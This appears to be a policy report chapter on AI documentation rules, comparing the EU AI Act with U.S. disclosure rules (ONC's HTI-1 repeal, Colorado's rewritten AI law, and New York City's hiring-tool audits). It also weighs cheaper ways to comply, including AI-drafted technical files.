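Reviewers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil society organisation, found little evidence directly linking documentation to better governance. Only eight of the 37 documentation proposals came with empirical evidence, and many of the others had shown only that someone could fill in the format. The reviewers generally favour documentation, which makes their cautious conclusion more credible.

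The most relevant experiment is in Boyd (2020), *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. It tested *datasheets*, standard documents that describe how a dataset was collected, what it contains and its suitable uses. Twenty-three people who build AI models, some of them students, planned a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify thieves. All received the same 171 photos, mostly of white men, and Boyd also gave 11 randomly chosen participants a datasheet. All the participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes. Boyd then interviewed them, asking directly about ethics last.

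| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 participants opened the datasheet, and the one who did not was the only one who never raised an issue. Four raised their first issue while reading it, some of them at a technical passage such as the description of how the photos were selected. So a plain account of the data can also prompt readers to raise ethical questions.

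The difference between seven and four is too small to show whether the datasheet had an effect. If it had none, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to it about 15% of the time. The experiment also ran in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants may have been unusually alert to racial bias. By the end of the interview, everyone without a datasheet had raised an issue. A colleague who asks "Could this harm anyone?" might achieve much of the same effect with far less effort.

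Participants also found it easier to notice a problem than to solve it. They disagreed about how to correct the imbalance in the photos, and one planned to automatically darken the skin of the people in them. Four participants, all of whom had received the datasheet, considered replacing the dataset. Winecoff and Bogen conclude from the study that people in both groups struggled to develop concrete plans.

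Boyd tested the effect of reading a document that someone else wrote. Her result is therefore relevant to the CV company if it buys a collection of CVs and the seller supplies a datasheet, but it does not show that having to write a datasheet would lead the company's own developers to build a fairer tool. To test that, researchers would have to assign some teams to write documentation during development and others not to, then compare the finished products.

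### Box-ticking and documents written afterwards

Documentation can influence a design only if developers write it while they can still change the design. Article 11 requires the technical documentation only before the sale, so the CV company could write nearly all of it in the final week. Participants in Wang and Groth's study said that teams usually created datasheets and model cards after the work was done, and that these soon became outdated. One engineer reported drawing diagrams of where data came from only "when something goes wrong". In some organisations, teams treated legal approval as a hurdle and, after clearing it, felt free to do as they liked until the next major review.

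One data scientist at a bank spent weeks every year writing a 200-page compliance report that described the team's technical work in plain language. Such a report may help regulators, but it can't influence the work because it is written after the work is finished.

*TechOps* (2025), which provides templates for the Act's documentation, found in its tests that many practitioners were unaware of the requirements, especially those without a legal background.

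At the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, developers judged each duty by who would benefit from it. In a workshop, the team placed 14 requirements on a chart of effort and impact. They rated logging, instructions for use and human oversight as useful to themselves or their customers. They put technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in a corner labelled "Money Pit", for high effort and low impact. The developers thought that the documentation and formal risk management mainly served auditors, and the researchers expect people to treat such duties superficially. Data governance was in that corner because the team does not train its own models and struggled to work out what the duty required.

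Logging helps both developers and authorities, because an authority investigating a complaint would want the same records that engineers use to trace errors. A file that an authority needs may be worth writing even if it doesn't help developers, but the law then has to rely on enforcement to ensure its quality.

The workshop changed some attitudes. One participant began to see governance "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product improvements for time and resources. The group was small, and the company's governance officer led the session, so some participants may have answered more favorably out of politeness.

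Developers who take the documentation seriously may lack the power to act on it. Winecoff and Bogen describe research in which practitioners recognised that identity was more complex than their data labels allowed, but their organisation kept the simple categories for business reasons. If the CV company's developer writes that the tool penalises applicants for taking parental leave, her manager may still decide to sell it, and her note would not help applicants until an authority read it.

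What companies reward also affects the quality of their documents. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research, reports that some practitioners now have performance targets that include good documentation of how a model performs over time, which encourages them to keep documenting it. Professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* said bonuses often depended on goals such as obtaining a compliance certificate, which pressured staff to assess systems favourably enough to pass. Such a bonus gives a developer a reason to leave out the problem with parental leave, which a documentation target would give them a reason to record.

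## How similar duties fared in the United States

American regulators and legislators have tried duties like those in the AI Act. A federal agency is about to abolish one set of disclosures, Colorado replaced another before it took effect, and few employers in New York City have published anything in response to a third set.

| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
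| Federal health-software rule (HTI-1) | Developers of certified record software | Hospitals and clinicians | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Developers and deployers of tools for important decisions | Deployers, the people affected, the state and the public | Never applied; its successor is due on 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers | Applicants and the public | In force since July 2023 |

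### Thirty-one facts about a medical prediction

Hospital record software often includes predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. A nurse who sees the alert is in much the same position as a recruiter who sees only a score of 72.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for this software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC could therefore reach most of the market without a general law on AI.

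In HTI-1, a rule it finalised in late 2023, ONC required developers to make 31 facts available about each predictive tool in their certified software. It calls these facts source attributes. Guidance from ONC extends the duty to tools that another company built, if the developer supplies them as part of its product. The facts include:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use, and uses it is not meant for;
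- the data used to train and test it;
- how well it performs, including tests for fairness and tests on outside data;
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. This put the information closer to the point of decision than a separate manual would. Developers also had to identify and reduce risks over the tool's lifetime, including risks to safety, fairness and privacy. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls these requirements the closest the United States had come to mandatory model cards.

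ONC expected the disclosures to pay for themselves by helping hospitals compare tools and choose more accurate ones. It estimated the benefit for two examples, sepsis and hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent. For sepsis alone, it forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years.

### Whether anyone looked

Developers had to comply from January 2025. Later that year, ONC proposed to remove the requirement in another rule, HTI-5. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one of the facts. It also knew of no hospital that had dropped an untested algorithm because of the facts. ONC concluded that its assumption about the value of the information had been wrong.

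A lack of public evidence is weak support for that conclusion. The facts had been available for less than a year, and hospitals have little reason to publish how often their staff open an information page. ONC did have figures for another function, which merges medication lists from different sources. They came from three large developers' test reports, which the same proposal would have cut back. One developer reported that its customers had reconciled 66 million medications. Developers could presumably have counted how often users opened the source attributes as well.

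The developers' trade association had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. This is plausible, because few people in the experiments on model cards expected to read one at work. But the association's members pay for the disclosures, so they have a reason to understate their value.

Clinicians may not have been the most important readers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, reports that some commenters on the proposal named a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams instead. Some evidence suggests that these teams used the information. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to an online guide, reports that the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards in their AI governance. The guide's checklist for new clinical AI tools includes a request for the source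 attributes. "Several" is vague, but this account is evidence against ONC's suggestion that not even administrators looked at the information.

The forecast savings also depended on what hospitals buy. Suppose that five members of a purchasing committee read a sepsis tool's information page, reject the tool and choose a better one for 2,000 clinicians, none of whom opens the page. Every patient benefits from the information even though only 0.25% of the staff have read it, and a count of clinicians' clicks would not capture this benefit.

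### What the repeal saves

ONC estimated that its proposal would save developers $1.53 billion. This is a present value, the worth today of all savings from 2027 onwards without an end date, with later savings discounted at 7% a year. If the savings are the same every year, they come to:

*yearly saving = present value × discount rate = $1.53 bn × 0.07 ≈ $107 m*

According to HHS, the US health department, the proposals would save developers 1.4 million hours in the first year, or up to 4,000 hours each on average. That implies about 350 developers, so each would save roughly $300,000 a year.

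These amounts cover ONC's whole proposal to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. The AI disclosures were part of one of those seven revisions, so they account for at most $107 million a year, and probably much less.

ONC later removed only 14 criteria, yet *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports slightly higher savings of $1.55 billion for the final rule. Either the 20 criteria ONC kept were cheap to meet, or it changed other parts of its calculation. Either way, the number of requirements removed is a poor guide to how much companies save.

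The sepsis forecast of up to $3 billion over ten years comes to at most $300 million a year. If the disclosures had achieved 36% of that, the benefit would have matched developers' total savings from the proposal. The comparison is rough because it uses the top of the forecast range and ignores discounting. Still, it shows that the case for repeal depends on the benefits having been far below the forecast, rather than on the size of the costs.

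ONC made that argument but did not quantify the benefits patients might lose. It expected its proposals to cost developers nothing to implement. The only cost it estimated was $284,132 for the time 644 reviewers would spend reading the proposal.

It also gave reasons that had little to do with whether anyone read the disclosures:

- **Unequal treatment.** The duty covered certified record software but not other technology companies that sell similar medical AI. ONC said it lacked the legal power to treat them all alike. This is a real disadvantage for certified developers, though Congress could also remove it by extending the duty to their competitors.
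- **Innovation.** Developers told ONC that the requirements were burdensome and held back new products.
- **Presidential policy.** In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review rules connected with his predecessor's order on safe AI. ONC had proposed the disclosures six months before that earlier order, but acknowledged that many of its aims were the same.

### Objections and the final rule

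A large majority of commenters opposed removing the AI disclosures, according to Nonalgorithmic. In a letter on the proposed removal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. Both sides can use this comparison, since most shoppers don't read nutrition labels, but those who do can choose different products.

ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead. It argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic objects that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the discrimination rule. That rule would not help a hospital find out that a sepsis alert misses half of all cases if the alert misses the same share in every group.

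Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule was much less sweeping than the proposal, but ONC still removed the AI disclosures and the risk management duty. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the developers, was pleased that the agency had adopted several of its recommendations. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

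Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts. A large hospital group has the bargaining power to get them, while a rural clinic may not. Developers could then lose part of their savings by having to answer a separate questionnaire from each customer.

Nonalgorithmic contrasts the repeal with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The public knows this because the government kept records and a civil liberties group sued to obtain them. A developer can't include such a figure in a description written before the sale, because it depends on how people use the tool, so good logs are more useful than a longer description for some purposes.

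### Colorado's law, rewritten before it applied

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. Legislators modelled it on the EU's approach, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and used the same terms, "high-risk" systems and "deployers". It covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, medical care and similar matters, so it would have applied to the CV tool.

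The law required developers to give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, testing, data governance and risks. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the documentation also had to include summaries of the training data, known harmful uses and known risks of discrimination. Developers also had to publish an inventory of their systems. If they discovered a risk of discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and their customers.

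Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite "reservations", as the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recalls, and its start then slipped repeatedly:

1. The original start date was 1 February 2026.
2. Attempts to amend the law failed in 2025, and legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026.
3. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to ComplianceHub.
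4. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The replacement, SB 26-189, had broad support from both parties, CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports. It drops the "high-risk" category and instead covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. The main duties changed as follows:

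| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers give deployers documentation | Yes | Yes, with less detail |
| Developers publish an inventory of their systems | Yes | No |
| Developers report known discrimination risks within 90 days | Yes | No |
| Deployers run a risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Deployers carry out impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Deployers inform the people affected | Yes | Yes |

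Ropes & Gray (2026) note that the new law also has exceptions for many health care organisations and for medical devices under FDA oversight. Unlike its predecessor, however, it has no exemption for small businesses that deploy such tools, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

The notices to individuals help explain why developers must still supply documentation. An employer that uses the CV tool in rejecting an applicant has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the tool played. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the applicant can then ask for the tool's name, version number and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The employer could hardly answer without information from the CV company.

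Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for three years, while the EU requires providers to keep their documents for ten. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If a court treated missing documentation for 100 customers as 100 violations, the maximum penalty would be $2 million, roughly the CV company's yearly turnover. In the EU, the company could be fined at most €60,000 for a breach.

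The start date is still uncertain in practice because the court's block also covers the replacement. As LawFuel explains, the state must first finish its detailed rules. xAI then has 28 days to ask for a longer block, and enforcement can't begin until 14 days after the court decides on that request.

Companies complained about the burden of Colorado's 2024 law, but none ever had to comply with it, so its costs were only forecast. Legislators dropped the risk programmes and impact assessments but kept a shorter form of the documentation. They may simply have cut the most expensive duties, since in the EU estimates company-wide procedures cost a small provider several times as much as the paperwork for its product. However, the duties Colorado cut fell mainly on deployers, whereas the EU estimates concern providers.

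### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 covers the kind of product the CV company sells, but places the duty on employers. They may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish information about the audit and notify candidates, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. For a tool that gives scores, this compares how often members of each group score above the median, the middle score of all applicants:

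*impact ratio = share of the group above the median ÷ share of the highest-scoring group above the median*

If equal numbers of men and women apply, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish 0.67 and keep using the tool. The required calculation also leaves out age and disability, and it does not show whether high scorers do better at the job.

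The auditor decides how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two audits of the same product may not be comparable. The published ratios, though reported to two decimal places, are therefore less informative to applicants than they appear.

Few employers have published anything, which has been the larger problem. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits in the first six months. In the most detailed study, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and applicant notices from 13 (3.3%).

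These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its tool. An employer whose recruiters consider the CV tool's score alongside an interview can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders can't check that conclusion because they don't know how the recruiters weigh the score.

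The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, which is unknown. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used one, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit can mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply to it.

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but a collection of published audits can also leave out employers that got a bad result and published nothing, either because they stopped using the tool or because they decided that the law didn't cover it. Stopping would protect applicants, while deciding that the law didn't apply would only hide the problem.

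### The comptroller's audit

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. His auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance site RiskTemplate.

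The 17 instances were potential violations, and one company may account for several, so they do not show what share of the companies broke the law. The contrast with the city's single finding is still striking because both sets of officials reviewed the same companies.

The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. An inspector who starts from published audits will mostly examine employers that have at least tried to comply. Complaints can't reveal the others if applicants don't know that a tool screened them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately.

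The department agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations. DLA Piper told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, so more audits may appear even if the law does not change.

### Politics, enforcement and what nobody measured

Colorado kept documentation for deployers in the same year that ONC removed it for hospitals, which suggests that governments do not abolish rules simply because they cost more than they achieve. Hospitals may need the documentation less than employers do, but the politics also differed. ONC was carrying out a president's policy on AI. Colorado's legislators were facing a lawsuit that the same administration had joined, and they agreed on a version that both parties could support.

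Colorado's decision to keep the documentation duties is not strong evidence that they work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislators often like disclosure because it looks cheap. The state's compromise shows which duties were politically acceptable, but nobody has yet tested whether employers will use the documents.

New York's experience is better evidence about enforcement than about audits. The city let employers judge whether the law covered them and rarely checked their answers, so few employers published the required documents. Nobody has shown what would happen to hiring if every covered employer published a sound audit. The CV company would find it harder to claim that the EU's law doesn't cover it, because that law names recruitment software as high-risk. The EU database could also give inspectors a list of tools, which New York lacks. But a shortage of inspectors could mean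 that companies produce few documents there too.

The end of the federal health rule could provide better evidence than the short time it was in force. Some hospitals will write the 31 facts into their contracts and others won't, so researchers could compare how accurate the two groups' sepsis tools are a few years later. This would test ONC's original forecast directly, though researchers would have to account for the hospitals that ask for the information probably being more careful buyers already.

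## Ways to lower the cost and what they give up

The American health department abolished its AI disclosures, but a legislator can also keep a duty and make it cheaper to meet. The EU tried this in July 2026 with shorter forms for smaller firms and a power to remove duplicated requirements. Other options would need no new law, or a very different one. They save different costs and lose different information:

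| Approach | What it mainly saves | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form | Writing time at smaller firms | Detail that an authority needs |
| Reusing files made under other laws | Writing the same facts twice | AI-specific facts that the other law doesn't cover |
| Drafting by AI | Writing time at any firm | Accuracy, and the developer's own reasoning |
| Short notices for users | Reading time | Warnings that the provider leaves out of the short version |
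| Required test results | Descriptions of how the provider works | The reasons for a fault |
| Liability for harm | Nearly all paperwork before the sale | Records that nobody keeps without a duty |

### A shorter form for smaller firms

The original AI Act let small and medium-sized enterprises supply simplified technical documentation. The amendment reproduced in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this option to small mid-caps. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet total of up to €129 million.

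A company that chooses the simplified version must use the Commission's form, and notified bodies must accept it. The German AI Association argues that without this duty to accept the form, assessors in different countries could each decide what "simplified" means. The association also wanted small mid-caps included because a single funding round or rapid hiring can push a young company over the size limit before its compliance work has caught up. The CV company is small enough to use the form under either version of the law and does not need a notified body's assessment.

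The European Commission estimated what small mid-caps would save:

*€8,000 × 25% = €2,000 per company*

*€2,000 × 1,250 companies = €2.5 million a year*

The €8,000 comes from the 2021 study. The Commission could not measure the saving because the form did not exist, so it assumed 25%, which it calls conservative. A saving of 10% would come to €1 million a year and one of 50% to €5 million. The €8,000 also includes €3,627 for informing customers, although the form simplifies only the technical documentation. A 25% saving on the remaining €4,390 would be about €1,100.

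The number of companies is doubtful too. The Commission started with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the Act's requirements affect 10% of the developers. Multiplying these figures gives about 520 companies. The result comes close to 1,250 only without the 41%. With 520 companies, the saving falls to about €1 million a year, or under €600,000 if each saves €1,100.

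Even the Commission's own €2.5 million is less than 1% of the €297 million to €433 million a year that it expected all its proposed changes to the AI Act to save. Most of that saving came from delaying the high-risk duties and dropping the duty to train staff in AI, but legislators kept a weaker version of the training duty. For the CV company, the simplified form would save far less than a lighter quality management system. If maintaining that system takes only a quarter of one employee's time instead of all of it, the company saves €46,800 a year, more than 20 times the €2,000 from the simplified form.

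How much information the form loses depends on its design. In May 2026, ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, noted in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission had yet to clarify what "simplified" would mean. The German AI Association, whose members would benefit, warned against a template so stripped down that notified bodies can't make a genuine assessment. If the form had a box for overall accuracy but none for accuracy on specific groups, an authority investigating the parental-leave complaint would lose its best starting point. It would lose much less if the form instead shortened the description of hardware and software components.

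EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil-rights groups, objects to choosing who benefits by company size. The groups consider size a poor proxy for risk, since a company with hundreds of employees can build systems used for surveillance. The Commission could instead let every provider shorten the items that authorities rarely need, while keeping the test results in full, so that larger firms would save money too.

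### One file for several laws

The amendment also lets the Commission limit duties that duplicate product safety law. It must do so by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. These can limit most of the duties on high-risk systems, including technical documentation, logs, instructions for use and quality management, under two conditions:

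1. The product law already provides an equivalent or higher level of protection.
2. The limitation does not reduce the overall protection that the AI Act provides.

The delegated acts must specify the systems, the duties and the extent of the relief. They can help medical device makers but not the CV company.

The saving on the technical file alone could be modest. The 2021 study assumed that a maker of regulated products could reuse half of a file costing €4,800, saving €2,400 per product. Avoiding a second quality management system or a second outside audit would save much more.

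Files required under two laws can have the same heading but different contents. A device maker might report overall accuracy under its own sector's law without breaking it down by group. If the Commission treated the two requirements as equivalent, the device maker could leave out the breakdown. The Commission therefore has to compare the laws item by item, which is slow.

Other changes allow compliance work to be reused outside product law. Systems that meet the cybersecurity requirements of a separate EU regulation on digital products also count as meeting those of the AI Act. The Commission must also request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together. Deployers that must assess the effects on fundamental rights may refer to sections of a data protection assessment they have already made.

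The German AI Association wants to go further, with a "fill in once" rule for the technical facts that several assessments share. EDRi accepts cross-references where the earlier assessment covers the same matter, but fears that organisations will claim this when it isn't true. According to the group, most data protection assessments focus on data security. An employer's assessment might therefore cover who can open the CVs but not whether the ranking penalises applicants for taking parental leave. Sharing only the description of the system would avoid most of the repeated writing without this risk, as long as organisations still did the separate analysis that each assessment requires.

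For machinery, the legislators went beyond reuse and left the safeguards to the sector's own law, which the Commission has until August 2028 to amend. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague. The driver has no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

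DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) says the change will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE's director general had earlier reached that total by adding up costs from different companies.

### Too much relief or too little

Consumer and civil-rights groups called the amendment deregulation, and much of the technology industry called it a missed opportunity. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC objects to extending privileges to larger companies and fears that future delegated acts will exempt more systems. The law's two conditions should limit such exemptions, but the Commission will judge whether they are met.

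The dispute over the public database shows how little money can be at stake in a transparency duty. Some software in a high-risk area only does a minor task, such as converting CVs into a common format, and its provider may conclude that the strict duties don't apply. The provider must still register it. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration, which it expected to take 2.5 hours at €40 an hour:

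*€100 × 1,485 companies = €148,500 a year*

The German AI Association supported the change because authorities could still demand the provider's internal assessment. EDRi replied that the authorities might not know whom to ask. This objection is strong because New York's inspectors had trouble finding employers that had disclosed nothing. The legislators kept the registration but removed two items from the public entry, the countries where the system is available and the provider's reasons for exempting itself. Leaving these out can save only part of the €100, but an outsider would need the reasons to challenge the exemption.

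CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, criticised the legislators in *AI Omnibus* (2026) for keeping the registration at all. It called the postponement of the high-risk duties the "bare minimum", according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. In *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission's Ambition* (2026), the software makers' association BSA said it was disappointed. MedTech Europe (2026) had wanted medical devices to go through a single process under their own sector's law, as machinery now will.

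On documentation, the Commission's figures support industry's complaint, since €2,000 a year will rarely decide whether a company launches a product. The groups' most serious objections concern the delay and the removal of machinery, which affect far more than paperwork. The technical file is confidential, so a less detailed one would mainly weaken scrutiny by authorities, though ECNL fears that the simplified form will reduce public scrutiny.

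### Letting AI write the file

AI drafting could save more than the simplified form would. In the 2021 estimate, it takes about 68 hours to describe the system, its development and its effects and to write the instructions, and another 150 hours to prepare the first technical file. If AI cut this total by three quarters, even after counting the time spent checking drafts, the CV company would save about 164 hours, or €5,200, in the first year.

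Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, tested whether AI can find gaps in a draft. They turned the proposed Act's documentation requirements into 65 questions and wrote drafts for two prototype systems, one for credit approval and one that predicts medical spending. About half of the required information was missing. They then ran two versions of ChatGPT and DoXpert, a tool that first retrieves the relevant passages for each question. The published rates imply these counts for both drafts together:

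| Tool | Correct answers | Gaps overlooked, of 67 | False alarms, of 63 items present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 49% | 66 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 70% | 9 | 30 |
| DoXpert | 82% | 19 | 4 |

DoXpert was the most accurate, but it missed twice as many gaps as ChatGPT-4. A provider that wants a complete file might prefer ChatGPT-4, because a developer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two, while a missed gap stays in the file. Both models are old, so current ones should do better.

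The researchers filled gaps that DoXpert had found, and the credit file grew from 10 pages to 21. When the tool reported that an assessment of human oversight was missing, they added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight. DoXpert then accepted the answer, but it can only check whether the text exists, not whether anyone at a bank oversees the system as described.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write entire model cards for 48 popular models, using the models' files and research papers. A jury of other AI models, whose verdicts no person verified, found no errors in 26 of the cards. The other 22 had 1.4 incorrect sections on average, so the jury judged about 2% of all sections to be wrong. Most errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about a quarter were unsupported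 guesses.

The gaps in the generated cards may matter more than the errors. The section on training datasets was empty in 17 of the generated cards, compared with 3 of the originals, and the section on caveats was empty in 12, compared with 3. Removing the research papers from the input changed the cards most. A company with 20 employees is unlikely to have published a paper about its ranking model, so an AI tool would have less to work from. If nobody recorded why the company chose its performance metric, the AI can only leave the section empty or invent a reason.

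Inspectors might not notice made-up documentation. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for high-risk systems that did not exist, including hiring tools. Legal experts typically rated their plausibility at 4 out of 5. A well-written file no longer shows even that someone spent time on it.

The same study found that AI can help authorities read such files. On a five-point compliance scale, the best of ten models came within one point of the experts' median rating for 113 of the 120 excerpts. Another model gave more lenient ratings than the experts in 54% of cases. An AI model that reads only the documents also can't detect a false accuracy figure any better than an official can.

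Some providers may not get as far as drafting the documentation. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free tools that tell a company which duties apply to it, two of which used AI. The recommendations in the tools' reports, including those for a CV-screening provider, often just restated the law without naming a concrete next step. The researchers warn that this could give companies a false sense of compliance.

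Developers who let AI write their documentation may also think less carefully about their product. There is little evidence that writing documentation improves products, but any such benefit depends on a person thinking about the answers. Suppose an AI tool writes that agreement with past recruiters is a suitable measure "because it reflects expert judgement". The developer might approve the sentence in a few seconds without considering that those recruiters may have disliked gaps in employment.

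The company can avoid this by having the AI fill in the version number, the hardware and the test results, and then ask the developer to justify the metric and describe the known weaknesses. Toma and colleagues' results suggest a similar division of work, because the generated cards differed most from the originals in sections that required interpretation. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues would suit such an interview. For example, it includes a question about whether the recruitment system's interactions with other software could affect its compliance.

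Software can also keep a file current by monitoring the system. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a chatbot for a regulated advisory service whose team rebuilt its document collection without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks, the rate of invented answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, while the chatbot's fact sheet stayed the same. An automated check detected the first rebuild by comparing digital fingerprints of the collection. For the CV company, a similar check could rerun the accuracy tests after every retraining and block the new version's release until a developer had looked at the results.

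### Short notices for users

A provider can keep the full file for authorities and give users only what they need at each point. For the CV tool, this could mean:

- a line beside the score, such as "less reliable for career changers: read the CV";
- one page for the employer that is deciding whether to buy the tool;
- the complete instructions for use, for the specialist who sets the recruiters' rules;
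- the technical file, for authorities.

This approach saves the provider little, because it must write the shorter versions as well as the complete instructions that Article 13 requires. But it does save readers time. If 300 recruiters each read a page in 3 minutes instead of a manual in 20, they save 85 hours in total, worth €2,720 at €32 an hour. The larger benefit is that most of them will read some instructions, when they would never have opened the manual.

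In the trial by Bogucka and colleagues, the one-page card led to better-argued emails than the full report did. Results for privacy notices were less favourable. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009) tested several formats with 749 internet users. With layered notices, which put a short summary in front of the full policy, people answered questions faster but less accurately than with ordinary policies. Readers who find a summary may not look for what it omits.

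What goes into the summary therefore matters, and the provider has a reason to put the tool's strengths there. A legislator could require the summary to include a few items, such as the groups for which the tool performs worst and the cases a person should check. A short compulsory list would be harder to evade than a general duty to be clear, and much cheaper to comply with than the full list in Article 13.

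### Required results instead of lists

Instead of asking for a description of how the company tested for bias, a legislator could require a result. Suppose the rule is that equally qualified applicants who took parental leave must reach the shortlist at least 80% as often as others. To detect a drop from 30% to 24% with the usual statistical certainty, the company needs:

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 855 CVs in each group*

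The software can score the CVs in minutes, so most of the cost lies in collecting suitable ones. An authority could collect them once for all providers. The company could repeat the test after each update, when a written description is most likely to be out of date. *VERA* (2026), which presents a tool for assessing AI systems, notes that documentation written after a test can no longer correspond to the test once engineers rerun it.

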